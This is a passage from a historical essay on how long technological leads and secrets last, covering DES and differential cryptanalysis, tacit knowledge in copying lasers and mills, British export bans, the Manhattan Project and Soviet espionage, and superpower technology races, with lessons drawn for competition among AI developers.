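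DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds. In each round it combines some message bits with key bits, by an operation called XOR that gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match, and feeds the result into eight lookup tables. An attacker who doesn't know the key cannot follow one message through this. But suppose the attacker has two messages encrypted and follows only the difference between them. If a and b are the two inputs and k is the key, then

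(a XOR k) XOR (b XOR k) = a XOR b,

and the key has dropped out. The tables do not treat all differences alike. For one particular input difference in the first table, only eight of the sixteen possible output differences ever occur, and one of them turns up for eight of the 32 possible pairs of inputs. An attacker can string such likely differences together across the rounds, wait for a pair of messages that fits the pattern, and deduce bits of the key from it.

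IBM defended against this with a rule that no output difference could come from more than eight of those 32 pairs. Each table the pattern passes through therefore multiplies its probability by at most about a quarter, and other rules forced any pattern to pass through many tables. Coppersmith cited an estimate that the attack needs about 160 trillion messages, chosen by the attacker and encrypted by a machine that holds the key.

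The government published the whole Data Encryption Standard (DES) cipher, but IBM withheld the reasons for its design after talks with the NSA. Outsiders suspected a hidden trapdoor. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, later wrote that disclosing the reasons would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, a powerful code-breaking technique, and weakened the American advantage over other countries.

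Differential cryptanalysis became public in stages. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the ideas against a different cipher. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining it, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir (1990) broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Their attack was faster than trying every key for versions of up to fifteen rounds, but the full cipher has sixteen.

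IBM's lead lasted about sixteen years, and the company kept silent for about twenty. Coppersmith was on the design team and admitted to strong opinions about it, so his account is hardly neutral. But anyone can check that the published tables follow the rules he listed, and they are unlikely to do so by chance.

### How often somebody else finds the same thing

Even complete loyalty among GCHQ's staff could not have stopped Diffie and Hellman, who invented public-key cryptography independently. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had already listed 148 discoveries and inventions made independently by more than one person, including calculus, the telephone, and sunspots, which four astronomers reported in 1611. The sociologist Robert Merton studied 264 cases in 1961. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes his hypothesis that "singletons,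 rather than multiples, are the exception requiring distinctive explanation". His evidence included the work of the chemist Henry Cavendish. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that many of Cavendish's discoveries were unknown to others when he died, and that other people made them again.

Critics complained that such lists count near-matches as the same invention. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, the innovation researcher behind a newer method of finding "idea twins" recalled that others had harshly criticized the 1922 paper for being vague about what counts as a twin. Ogburn and Thomas conceded that one discoverer's contribution was often more complete than another's. White, for example, believed that Avicenna had mentioned forceps in the eleventh century, while Donaldson credited Albucasis, whose instrument was apparently meant for removing a dead child. A loose definition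 could make Albucasis's instrument an earlier discovery of the Chamberlens' secret, but it would not have helped a surgeon deliver a living baby.

For judging secrecy, a second version should count as a reinvention if it does the same job as the first. Cocks's method and the MIT one easily meet this test, since Ellis described them as variants of a single method. Some reinventions also meet a stricter test. *Re-inventing Willis*, a survey of mathematical models, counts a rediscovery only when the second person reached the same result in the same way. By that rule, six later groups rediscovered the branching process, a model of how family lines grow or die out, between the 1870s and 1944, even though the original work wasn't secret.

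Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to replace hand-made lists of multiple discoveries with citation data. They counted papers as the same discovery if later researchers cited each of them in place of the same older paper. Merton's model implied that the number of discoverers per discovery should follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a steady average rate. Li and colleagues instead found that a few discoveries had far more discoverers than that distribution predicts, and the same was true of Merton's own cases. They still concluded that he was right about inevitability. However, their measure is loose. For example, they count the double helix as discovered independently by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling and by James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's unpublished data.

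A more basic objection is that a list of coincidences, however strict, cannot show how common they are. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that also counted the discoveries made only once. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology the figure was 2.9% of proteins. If an idea has a constant chance p of turning up elsewhere in any year, the chance that it stays undiscovered for T years is

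(1 − p)^T.

If an idea has a 2 to 3% chance of being rediscovered each year, it has a 54 to 67% chance of going twenty years without a second discoverer. At 10% a year, that chance falls to 12%. Clancy thought that important ideas are closer to 10%, because more people work on them. In the protein data, the busiest cluster of related proteins received almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical one. Ideas whose importance nobody sees in advance are the exceptions.

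Isolated communities can go a long time without learning of work done elsewhere. Clancy quotes the American mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in the country who might help. After the Cold War, it emerged that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

Leaks and rediscovery together set how long a secret can last. Suppose that m insiders each have a yearly chance q of giving it away, and n rival groups each have a yearly chance p of finding it themselves. If the chances are small and independent, the secret will last on average about

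1 / (mq + np) years.

In an invented example, twenty insiders each have a 0.5% chance per year of leaking a secret, and five rival groups each have a 2% chance per year of discovering it themselves. Leaks and rediscovery then each add a risk of about 10% a year, and the secret lasts about five years on average. If no insider ever leaked it, it would still last only about ten years, because rivals could discover it. The example illustrates why better security eventually stops helping.

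### Testing the conditions for a long secret

Four explanations recur in these histories: studying the product does not reveal the process, few people know the process, rivals don't realise there is anything to look for, and few people are searching.

| Secret | How long rivals went without | Product hides the process | Few know | Rivals unaware | Few searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silk, from the Mediterranean | About 600 years | Yes | No | No | Probably |
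| Porcelain, from Europe | Nearly 200 years | Yes | No | No | At first |
| Porcelain, from Vienna | 9 years | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Greek fire | Never recovered | Mostly | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Forceps | Over 100 years | No | Yes | Only at first | Probably |
| Public-key cryptography | Up to 6½ years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Differential cryptanalysis | About 16 years | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | No |

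Public-key cryptography met every condition but stayed secret for the shortest time, so the conditions cannot be enough to keep an invention secret for long. The older secrets may have lasted longer mainly because so few people were doing research of any kind. GCHQ was keeping its secret just as businesses were starting to need encryption and universities were starting to study it, and two determined people at Stanford were enough to reinvent public-key cryptography.

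Differential cryptanalysis fits badly for a different reason. Many cryptanalysts had been trying to break DES since its adoption and had its full design, but they didn't know which idea would help, and the technique stayed out of the open literature for thirteen years. Biham and Shamir began work on it in 1988 and had published it by 1990.

The evidence that secrets last until capable people start searching in the right place is partly circular, because historians often infer from the lack of success that few people were searching. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that lists of multiple discoveries include the scientists who solved a problem but usually leave out how many others tried and failed. He therefore thought that discovery was inevitable only under conditions that nobody had yet identified, and warned that if funders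 backed just one team per problem, a solution might no longer be inevitable.

Making a product that doesn't reveal how it was made clearly helps against a rival who has only the product, as European potters found. It helps much less against a rival who can hire people who know the process. A hidden AI training method is also harder to protect because many rivals know it exists and are looking for it. The number of people who know a secret seems to matter less than whether a rival can reach them. People across whole provinces of China knew how to raise silkworms, yet the Romans never learned, while Meissen lost its porcelain monopoly when one kiln master agreed to move to Vienna.

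## Copying that depends on skilled people

The Vienna porcelain factory needed a man from Meissen partly because running the kilns is hard to learn from a recipe. Written instructions often leave out part of what a skilled person does, either because the writer is hiding it or because the writer doesn't know that it matters. Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found both among physicists trying to copy a new laser.

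### The TEA laser

In the late 1960s many laboratories wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get a more powerful beam, but an electric current tends to jump through dense gas as a spark instead of spreading evenly. In 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem by sending the current across the laser instead of along it, in pulses too short for a spark to form. It kept the device secret for two years and announced it in January 1970 as the transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser.

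The laser was not large, and the equipment cost only £500 to £2,000. Anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Collins interviewed people at all of them, and later at the North American laboratories that had helped them. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. In four of the twelve transfers of know-how he traced, somebody had gone to work at the other laboratory for a time.

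It also mattered whom they asked. Two people described trying to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed. Even visitors to a successful laboratory often went home, failed, and had to go back, because their hosts did not fully understand why their own laser worked. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British group found such precision impossible and lost perhaps six months. Another British group filed the electrodes roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

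Scientists also withheld some information that they could have put into words. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. British scientists said that anyone could come and look around, but some answered only what visitors asked, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask could learn very little.

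These findings may apply less well to other fields. Collins admitted that his chosen field probably suited his argument unusually well, since it was new and practical and few of the scientists could have learned the skills as students. Experts also needed less help than one might conclude from the story. One British government laboratory and one in France were no more than six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version. Better documents might also have narrowed the gap. A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American university was trying to build a laser from it, although its first step was to telephone the authors.

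Delays can be much longer when skilled people are hard to reach. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a Moscow group measured how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal, about twenty years before anybody in the West managed to repeat the measurements. The method included hanging the crystal from a silk thread greased with pig fat, and the exact technique was too subtle to describe. Western scientists succeeded only after a group from Glasgow had visited Moscow and a member of the Moscow team had visited Glasgow, so missing skill explains at least part of the delay.

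### Britain's attempt to keep its artisans at home

A government might protect a lead by stopping skilled people from leaving, and Britain tried this for more than a century. A notice in The Gazette, the government's newspaper, listed the penalties. Under a law of 1718, artisans who practised their trade abroad and ignored an order to return within six months lost their property in Britain and the right to inherit any more. From 1749, anyone who recruited an artisan for a foreign country faced a £500 fine and a year in prison. The 1749 law also banned the export of tools for making wool and silk. Between 1774 and 1786, Parliament extended that ban to machinery for cotton, iron and steel, and to models and plans of that machinery.

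The government relied heavily on rewards to enforce these laws. A customs officer who seized banned tools received half of what they fetched at auction, and a private person who successfully sued an exporter received half the fine. But Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, concluded from the Board of Trade's records that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the officials' ingenuity. According to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's article, smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. Jeremy also quotes a letter from Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler who reached Boston with his tools. When the American customs officers asked whether he had sworn a false oath to get out of England, he made them laugh by reciting a line of verse that blames such oaths on the people who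 demand them.

In 1824 a House of Commons committee gave up on the laws against artisans emigrating. It resolved that stopping a determined artisan from leaving was "extremely difficult, if not impossible", according to Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates. The committee had also heard that the laws kept many artisans abroad who wanted to come home but wrongly believed they would be punished if they did.

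Parliament repealed the emigration laws that year but kept the ban on exporting machinery until 1843. In an 1826 debate, recorded in Hansard under *exportation of machinery*, a speaker complained that British firms had to turn down foreign orders while skilled machine makers emigrated to build the same machines abroad.

Rosenbloom (2025), in *The Industrial Revolution in the United States*, judged the bans largely ineffective and found that most new British technologies were in use overseas within ten years. He takes these dates for continental Europe from notes by the economic historian Gregory Clark.

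| Invention | First use on the Continent | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen steam engine | 1721 | 9 |
| Spinning jenny | 1772 | 4 |
| Watt steam engine | 1778 | 3 or 4 |
| Water frame | 1779 | 10 |
| Spinning mule | 1799 | 20 |

Nobody knows how long the lags would have been without the bans, so the table can't prove that the laws did nothing. It does suggest that any delay they added was usually a matter of years. In *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry*, Jeremy thought the greatest barrier to the spread of cotton technology was the industry's own secretiveness.

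#### Samuel Slater

Americans quickly copied the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that spun several threads at once. Two were running in Philadelphia within five years of the British patent. The water frame, which Richard Arkwright patented in 1769, took them much longer to copy. In 1787 British customs officers foiled a scheme by the American Tench Coxe to smuggle out its plans, but according to Rosenbloom, Coxe obtained models another way within a year.

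America needed a skilled worker as well as models of the machines to get a working mill. Moses Brown, a merchant in Rhode Island, already had spinning machines, but they didn't work. In December 1789 he hired Samuel Slater, who had spent seven years in an English mill, rising from apprentice to overseer. The National Park Service's *Early American Manufacturing* recounts that Slater had memorised the details of the water frame and passed as a farmer to leave England. American bounties for textile technology had attracted him. He judged Brown's machines useless and built new ones with the help of local mechanics. The National Park Service's *Slater Mill* dates the first successful run to December 1790, a year after Brown hired him.

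Slater did in one year what Brown had failed to do without him, but he did not have to train a skilled workforce. The water frame needed so little skill to operate that children ran the first mill. The scarce skill was building and adjusting the machines, so one emigrant who had it could start an industry.

Britain therefore kept its lead over America in water-frame know-how for about 21 years, but its lead in production lasted far longer. In 1800 the United States had about 2,000 cotton spindles and Britain had 3.3 million. Even in the 1880s, the United States had only about a third as many spindles as Britain. Rosenbloom attributes the early gap to Britain's larger scale and cheaper labour and capital. American cotton mills began to multiply after December 1807, when Congress cut off trade with Britain and so removed their main competitor.

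The American iron industry shows that a published method can be of little help without the right materials and skills. American ironmasters knew that the British smelted with coke, but they kept using older methods into the 1830s because they had no cheap supply of suitable coal. When canals brought them anthracite, a harder coal, they couldn't smelt iron with it. A Pennsylvania company solved the problem in the early 1840s by bringing over David Thomas, a Welsh ironmaker.

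### Inventors who shared on purpose

While Parliament was trying to keep machines in the country, mine engineers in Cornwall were publishing how their steam engines were designed and how well they worked. The engines pumped water out of copper and tin mines, and coal was expensive in Cornwall. James Watt's patent had held back other engineers' improvements until it expired in 1800. In 1811 the mines started a monthly report, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which published each engine's design and how much water it lifted per bushel of coal, so engineers could see which designs worked best and copy them. Efficiency rose steadily, and Cornwall came to lead the world in steam engineering. Its engineers took out only 9 of the 1,007 British steam engine patents granted between 1813 and 1852.

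Bessen and Nuvolari, in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*, asked why this openness did not ruin the mines. Rivals who can copy an improvement would usually be expected to produce more, which lowers the price and eliminates the inventor's extra profit. But mines that shared could still make a profit. Dolcoath, the mine in their sample that reported its engines most often, paid out about £905,000 in dividends on an investment of £45,000. Sharing did not guarantee a profit, though. Cook's Kitchen also reported its engines and paid out only about £29,000 on an investment of £175,000.

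Their explanation is that the new technology was competing mainly with an older and more expensive one. Suppose that hand weavers spend 10 cents to make a yard of cloth, while a power loom makes it for 5 cents plus 2 cents for the cost of the loom. (The figures are invented.) If there are too few power looms to supply the whole market, some hand weavers stay in business and the price is still 10 cents. The profit per yard for the owner of a power loom is

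price − running cost − capital cost = 10 − 5 − 2 = 3 cents.

Now suppose one owner finds a way to cut the running cost to 4 cents, which raises the profit to 4 cents. If the owner tells a neighbour, the neighbour's profit rises too. But the neighbour's looms are already running at full capacity, so the neighbour can't make extra cloth that would push the price down, and the first owner still makes 4 cents. The neighbour may return the favour with the next improvement.

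This stops working once power looms have replaced hand weaving and anyone can build more of them. Competition then brings the price down to 7 cents a yard, the full cost of making cloth on an ordinary power loom. An owner who keeps the improvement secret can make cloth for 6 cents and earn an extra cent a yard. If every mill has the improvement, the price falls to 6 cents and no mill makes that extra cent.

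American power weaving followed this pattern fairly closely. William Gilmour, a mechanic from Scotland, built a power loom in Rhode Island in 1817, didn't patent it, and let another mechanic have the drawings for $10. The Boston Manufacturing Company patented its rival design but soon lost interest in selling licences, because a licence brought in a single payment of $15 while a loom in its own mill earned more than $200 a year. By 1833 power looms had driven out hand weaving and British imports of coarse cloth. Free sharing then mostly stopped, and the number of loom patents rose sharply.

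The mills' output grew by about 42% a year from 1815 to 1824, but power looms still took about two decades to replace the older methods, largely because so few people knew how to build and run the machines. Gilmour himself could not get his loom to work until a weaver with experience of English looms showed him how. Giving away the drawings was therefore fairly safe, since most people who might read them could not have used them. Bessen and Nuvolari remarked in a 2017 version of the paper that often only a restricted community has the skill to apply the knowledge being shared.

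American makers of Bessemer steel, a cheap steel used for rails, also shared their methods while skilled people were scarce. From 1867 the licensed mills opened their plants to one another, trained each other's staff and held regular meetings of their engineers. The group stopped admitting new members in 1877, when its steel first made up more than half of the rail market.

Bessen and Nuvolari chose three episodes in which sharing was already known to have happened, so their study can't show how often sharing is profitable. They also assume that no single firm is large enough to set the price. Cornwall doesn't fit this assumption well, because it mined about two-thirds of the world's copper in the 1820s. However, the limited number of good deposits kept any one mine from expanding at will.

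Leading AI developers meet some of these conditions. A shortage of chips can limit how much each of them sells, and much of what they sell replaces more expensive human work. But they compete directly with each other, and customers can often switch models easily. There are only a few of them, and each hopes to take a large share of the market. If this reasoning is right, they should publish less as competition between them grows, and they have. The reasoning covers only profit, however. A developer that worries about what a rival might do with the technology has a reason for secrecy even when sharing would not reduce its profits.

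### When employees change sides

Firms that depend on scarce skills can try to pay people enough to stay. Alexander Holley, who designed most of the early American Bessemer plants, was one of three or four people in the country who could build and run one. Andrew Carnegie paid the superintendent of one steelworks almost $50,000 a year, a huge salary at the time. AI developers have also been bidding for researchers. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited a group from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new laboratory.

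Employers also use non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor for some time after they leave. Michigan's courts refused to enforce these agreements until 1985, when the state legislature repealed the law against them, apparently by accident. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found from patent records that inventors in Michigan then became less likely to change employers, compared with inventors in states that still refused to enforce the agreements. The effect was stronger for inventors with narrow technical specialities, who are probably the ones a rival would most want.

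Such contracts therefore seem to slow the movement of skilled people, though the study did not measure how much longer their employers stayed ahead. They are of little use to many AI developers, because California enforces almost no non-compete agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters there.

That leaves trade-secret law, which can be hard to use against a competitor, as a recent case shows. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets through former xAI employees. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on June 15, 2026, finding that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to misappropriate secrets (*OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*, The Straits Times, 2026). xAI had already rewritten its complaint once, and Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reported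 that she did not allow another attempt. She found that xAI still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information.

In dismissing the suit, the court ruled on whether xAI had a case to argue, not on how much OpenAI learned from the people it hired. An employer can benefit a lot from new hires without anyone breaking the law. Engineers who take no files still remember roughly which approaches failed and have a feel for when a training run is going wrong, and a court order could not easily remove that knowledge.

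However, the research managers surveyed in the 1980s rated hiring a rival's staff below doing their own research as a way to learn about its technology. This is probably because they were thinking of established competitors, whose staff already had most of the necessary skills. Moses Brown had nobody who could build a water frame, so a single recruit made an enormous difference. The leading AI developers are more like the established competitors, and can probably work out much of what a rival has done from a hint. A newcomer with the same hint might need to hire a whole team.

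Tacit knowledge can therefore protect a leader for years against a rival that has only documents, but that protection can end within months if a few people change jobs. Their departure may also hurt the leader more than a theft of documents would, because a company keeps its files when they are copied but has to manage without its best engineers when they leave.

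## Military leads: the atomic bomb, stealth aircraft and other races

A wartime government can do far more than a company to stop its skilled people from joining a rival. The scientists who designed the American atomic bomb lived behind a fence in the New Mexico desert, and the army read their letters. Even so, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the first American test. In stealth aircraft, which radar can barely detect, the United States stayed ahead for decades, even though Soviet analysts read about the programme in the trade press within a year of the first studies.

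### How the Soviet Union got the bomb

Much of the basic science was public before 1940. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, and published almost at once. In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had already thought of the chain reaction, in which each split atom causes more than one other to split. He told hardly anybody, because he saw that it might make a bomb possible. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) reports that only one other physicist had the idea before Hahn's discovery. After news of fission spread in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week. The chance that somebody will rediscover an idea can therefore rise suddenly when someone publishes the missing piece.

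Szilard asked other physicists to keep their fission results secret. Fermi wanted to publish but accepted a majority vote against it. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its results in March and April 1939. A week after the team's April article, the New York Times discussed the possibility of huge explosions, and German officials held a secret meeting on fission the same day.

American physicists gradually began to withhold their results. At Szilard's urging, Fermi kept back a measurement showing that graphite was suitable for reactors. German physicists had got this measurement wrong, so they gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Secrecy alone does not explain why the Germans failed to correct their mistake, because Soviet physicists had published the correct result in an American journal in 1940 and the Germans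 apparently never noticed it.

The Manhattan Project, the full-scale American programme that began in 1942, kept its designs, industrial methods and costs secret. Ord puts American spending on the bomb up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 money. About 125,000 people worked on the project at its peak. About two-thirds of the money went on building the facilities and only about 8% on scientific work. Nobody knew beforehand what a bomb would cost. In 1941 the MAUD committee, a group of British government scientists, estimated that a suitable uranium plant would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than forty times as much.

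Soviet scientists noticed that the names of prominent physicists and chemists had disappeared from the journals, and concluded from their absence that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

Soviet spies supplied the rest. In September 1941 John Cairncross, the private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD committee's report. American scientists learned of the findings at about the same time, because the official in charge of their programme had filed his copy away without showing it to them. In March 1943 spies told Soviet physicists about plutonium, an artificial element that can replace the scarce form of uranium in a bomb. A 1940 paper by an American team had pointed towards it, but the Soviet physicists found this paper only after the spies had told them why it mattered.

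The most valuable material came from the Los Alamos laboratory. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, and Theodore Hall, an American physicist who was 19 when he volunteered to spy, each passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, having two sources reassured the leaders of the Soviet project that the design wasn't American disinformation. This mattered because they had reason to think they would be executed if the first test failed. In all, the spies handed over about 10,000 pages.

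Most of these spies acted from conviction. The Soviet Union was an ally at the time, and Hall told his contact that the country should not have to face blackmail at a peace conference. The Manhattan Project needed talent too badly to be selective, so it admitted people with communist pasts.

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 then showed everyone that the bomb worked. Days later the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how its scientists had built it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted the report to set a clear limit on what his former staff could discuss. It left out the most sensitive details but gave Soviet engineers a list of problems to solve. The first printing included a sentence about a difficulty with reactors that the editors had meant to omit, and they removed it from the second. Soviet readers compared the two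 versions line by line and noticed the problem because the sentence had been removed.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test on 16 July 1945. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

### Proof, stolen designs and uranium

Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Ord cites Richard Rhodes, who put the saving at two years, mainly because Soviet physicists learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without spies. If these estimates are right, perfect security would have stretched the American lead from four years to five or six.

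Knowing that an atomic bomb was possible may have been worth a lot, though nobody has estimated how much. A government that starts such a project without knowing the cost can spend heavily and get nothing. In 1943 the Soviet programme had only about 20 scientists. Stalin greatly expanded it right after Hiroshima, when he could be sure that the money would produce a weapon. Once the Americans had used the bomb, no security system could have hidden the fact that one could be built.

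The Soviet programme was still limited by its industry and its supply of uranium. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's supply of high-grade uranium ore. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, said that uranium captured in Germany brought forward his first plutonium-producing reactor by about a year. That one stockpile may therefore have saved half as much time as all the Soviet spying, or even as much.

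These savings don't simply add up, because a country needs both a design and the material to make a bomb. If the design is ready after a time D and the material after a time M, the bomb is ready after

T = max(D, M).

Suppose, with invented figures, that spies cut D from five years to three. If M is four years, the bomb takes four years instead of five, so the spies save one year, but if M is five years or more, they save nothing. The real spies saved more time because they also shortened M. Soviet ore was poor, and building a uranium bomb from it would have been slower and more expensive, but it was good enough for making plutonium. The Western attempt to corner the ore might have worked much better if the plutonium design had stayed secret.

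Knowing how to design a bomb was not enough to build one quickly. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and legally took their experience home, but Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used interviews with designers and the history of how the bomb spread to study how much weapons design relies on tacit knowledge, or skill that isn't written down. They argued that it relies on this so heavily that a country with somebody else's documents would still have to reinvent part of the work. They also suggested that if every designer retired without training a successor, nuclear weapons would be, in a qualified sense, uninvented. Their argument could help explain why the Soviet, British and French programmes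 all took longer than the three years of full-scale American effort. But those countries also had less money, and some had far fewer leading physicists, so the delays alone don't show how much a lack of skill slowed them down.

### What Ord draws from the case

Ord thinks the spies' success is the most worrying part of the story for AI. Key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough, even though it was wartime and the committees were top secret. He expects an AI project with security as good as that of Los Alamos to leak at a similar rate. Its rivals would then be only just behind, so it would have almost no time to spend on safety. He concludes that developers should work on safety alongside capabilities instead of leaving it until the end.

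Ord himself raises the main objection, that only the Soviet Union spied so well. It had a network of ideological recruits that few other states could match. He guesses that spying will remain very effective anyway, partly because new beliefs, such as a commitment to openness in technology, could motivate leaks in the same way.

A bigger problem with the argument is that a leak rate is a good estimate of the lead only when ideas are what rivals lack. The ideas behind the bomb leaked within two years at most, but the Soviet bomb took four, because the Soviet Union still had to build the reactors and find the uranium. The estimate therefore suits an AI developer whose advantage is a clever training method, while one whose advantage is an enormous number of chips is less exposed to leaks.

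Ord also found that not knowing what a rival is doing can speed up a race. Many of the scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In 1942 the German army had given up on building one, and some of the scientists might have stopped work had they known. In 1943 a few of them began theoretical work on radioactive poisons because they feared that Germany might be preparing to use some. But better information could also have made things worse, because German leaders would very likely have expanded their own programme if they had known in 1942 how serious the Americans were.

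### What the monopoly was worth

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. The two bombs it dropped on Japan may have led to its surrender, though the Soviet Union declared war on Japan that same week and historians still argue about which mattered more.

After that, the United States gained surprisingly little from its monopoly. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would have handed its nuclear weapons to an international agency if every other country accepted the agency's control. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily have been outvoted. In 1948 he blockaded West Berlin even though only the Americans had the bomb.

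Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear advantage while it lasted. Bostrom notes in *Superintelligence* that the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated attacking the Soviet Union, or threatening to, before it could build nuclear weapons. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or at least been in a position to get one.

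Members of Katja Grace's online reading group disagreed about whether the United States could have used its early lead in atomic bombs to dominate the world. One reader thought it could have, by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and quickly replacing the bombs it used. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing a very large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany in 1941 and 1942. This reader argued that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it, and that Stalin might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Grace added that even a successful attack would have put a large country in charge, which is very different from a small team taking over the world.

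The American monopoly on the atomic bomb probably gave the country limited military power in the early years. The United States could make the weapon four years before any other country, but it needed most of that time to make enough bombs to matter. Even in 1948 it had fewer than 100, and it would have had to deliver them in slow propeller-driven bombers. A lead in AI might turn into power faster, since copying a finished model takes minutes, though running millions of copies would still require a great many chips.

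### Six races between the superpowers

Bostrom used the atomic bomb as one of six cases to estimate how far ahead the leader of an important project usually is. His dates and lags are as follows.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 | Britain, 1952 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 | Britain, 1957 |
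| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 | Britain, 1968 (bought from the United States) |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 | Britain, 1979 |

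The six lags average about 26 months and their median is 20, but none was close to either figure. Three were four months or less, and the other three were three years or more.

Several of the figures depend on what counts as having the technology. The hydrogen bomb's row gives the year 1953, but its lag of 36 months runs to a Soviet test in November 1955, which Ord describes as the first true Soviet fusion bomb. The 1953 test got most of its energy from fission, and counting it would cut the lag to nine months. In human spaceflight, Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961, while Alan Shepard's flight the next month didn't reach orbit. The first American to orbit was John Glenn in February 1962, ten months after Gagarin. For intercontinental missiles, even the winner is debatable, because the Soviet Union flew one over a long distance more than a year before the United States did.

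The choice of cases matters even more, because Bostrom picked technologies that both superpowers considered important for military reasons or prestige. In every case, a rich and determined rival was already trying to develop the technology. In the short races, that rival had its own rockets well under way before the leader succeeded. The three short races also overlap heavily, since the rocket that launched the first satellite was a Soviet intercontinental missile, and a version of it carried Gagarin. The six cases therefore provide rather less evidence than six independent ones would.

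Followers with fewer resources took much longer. The third country arrived five to nine years after the first in five of the races, and 42 years after in human spaceflight. A sample of races between superpowers also leaves out technologies that only one of them pursued to completion. No other country has landed people on the Moon since the United States first did in 1969, but none has spent nearly as much on trying, so it would be odd to call this a lead of more than half a century.

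Bostrom thought that a follower may find it harder to catch up after falling too far behind. He compared the two sides to racing cyclists. A rider close behind the leader is sheltered from the wind, but loses that shelter by dropping too far back. A country that is too far behind may similarly lack the tools and understanding to use what the leader has discovered. Stealth aircraft are probably the best military example of this.

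### Why stealth was so hard to copy

Westwick (2021), in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, traces the American programme back to 1974. Soviet-made air defences had just inflicted heavy losses on American-made aircraft in Vietnam and the Middle East. The air force and the defence research agency DARPA set out to cut the distance at which Soviet radar could detect an aircraft to a tenth. That is harder than it sounds. If σ is how large an aircraft appears to a radar, the distance R at which the radar can detect it follows

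R ∝ σ^(1/4),

so making R ten times smaller means making σ smaller by a factor of 10⁴, or 10,000. An ordinary aeroplane shrunk by that factor would be about the size of a gnat.

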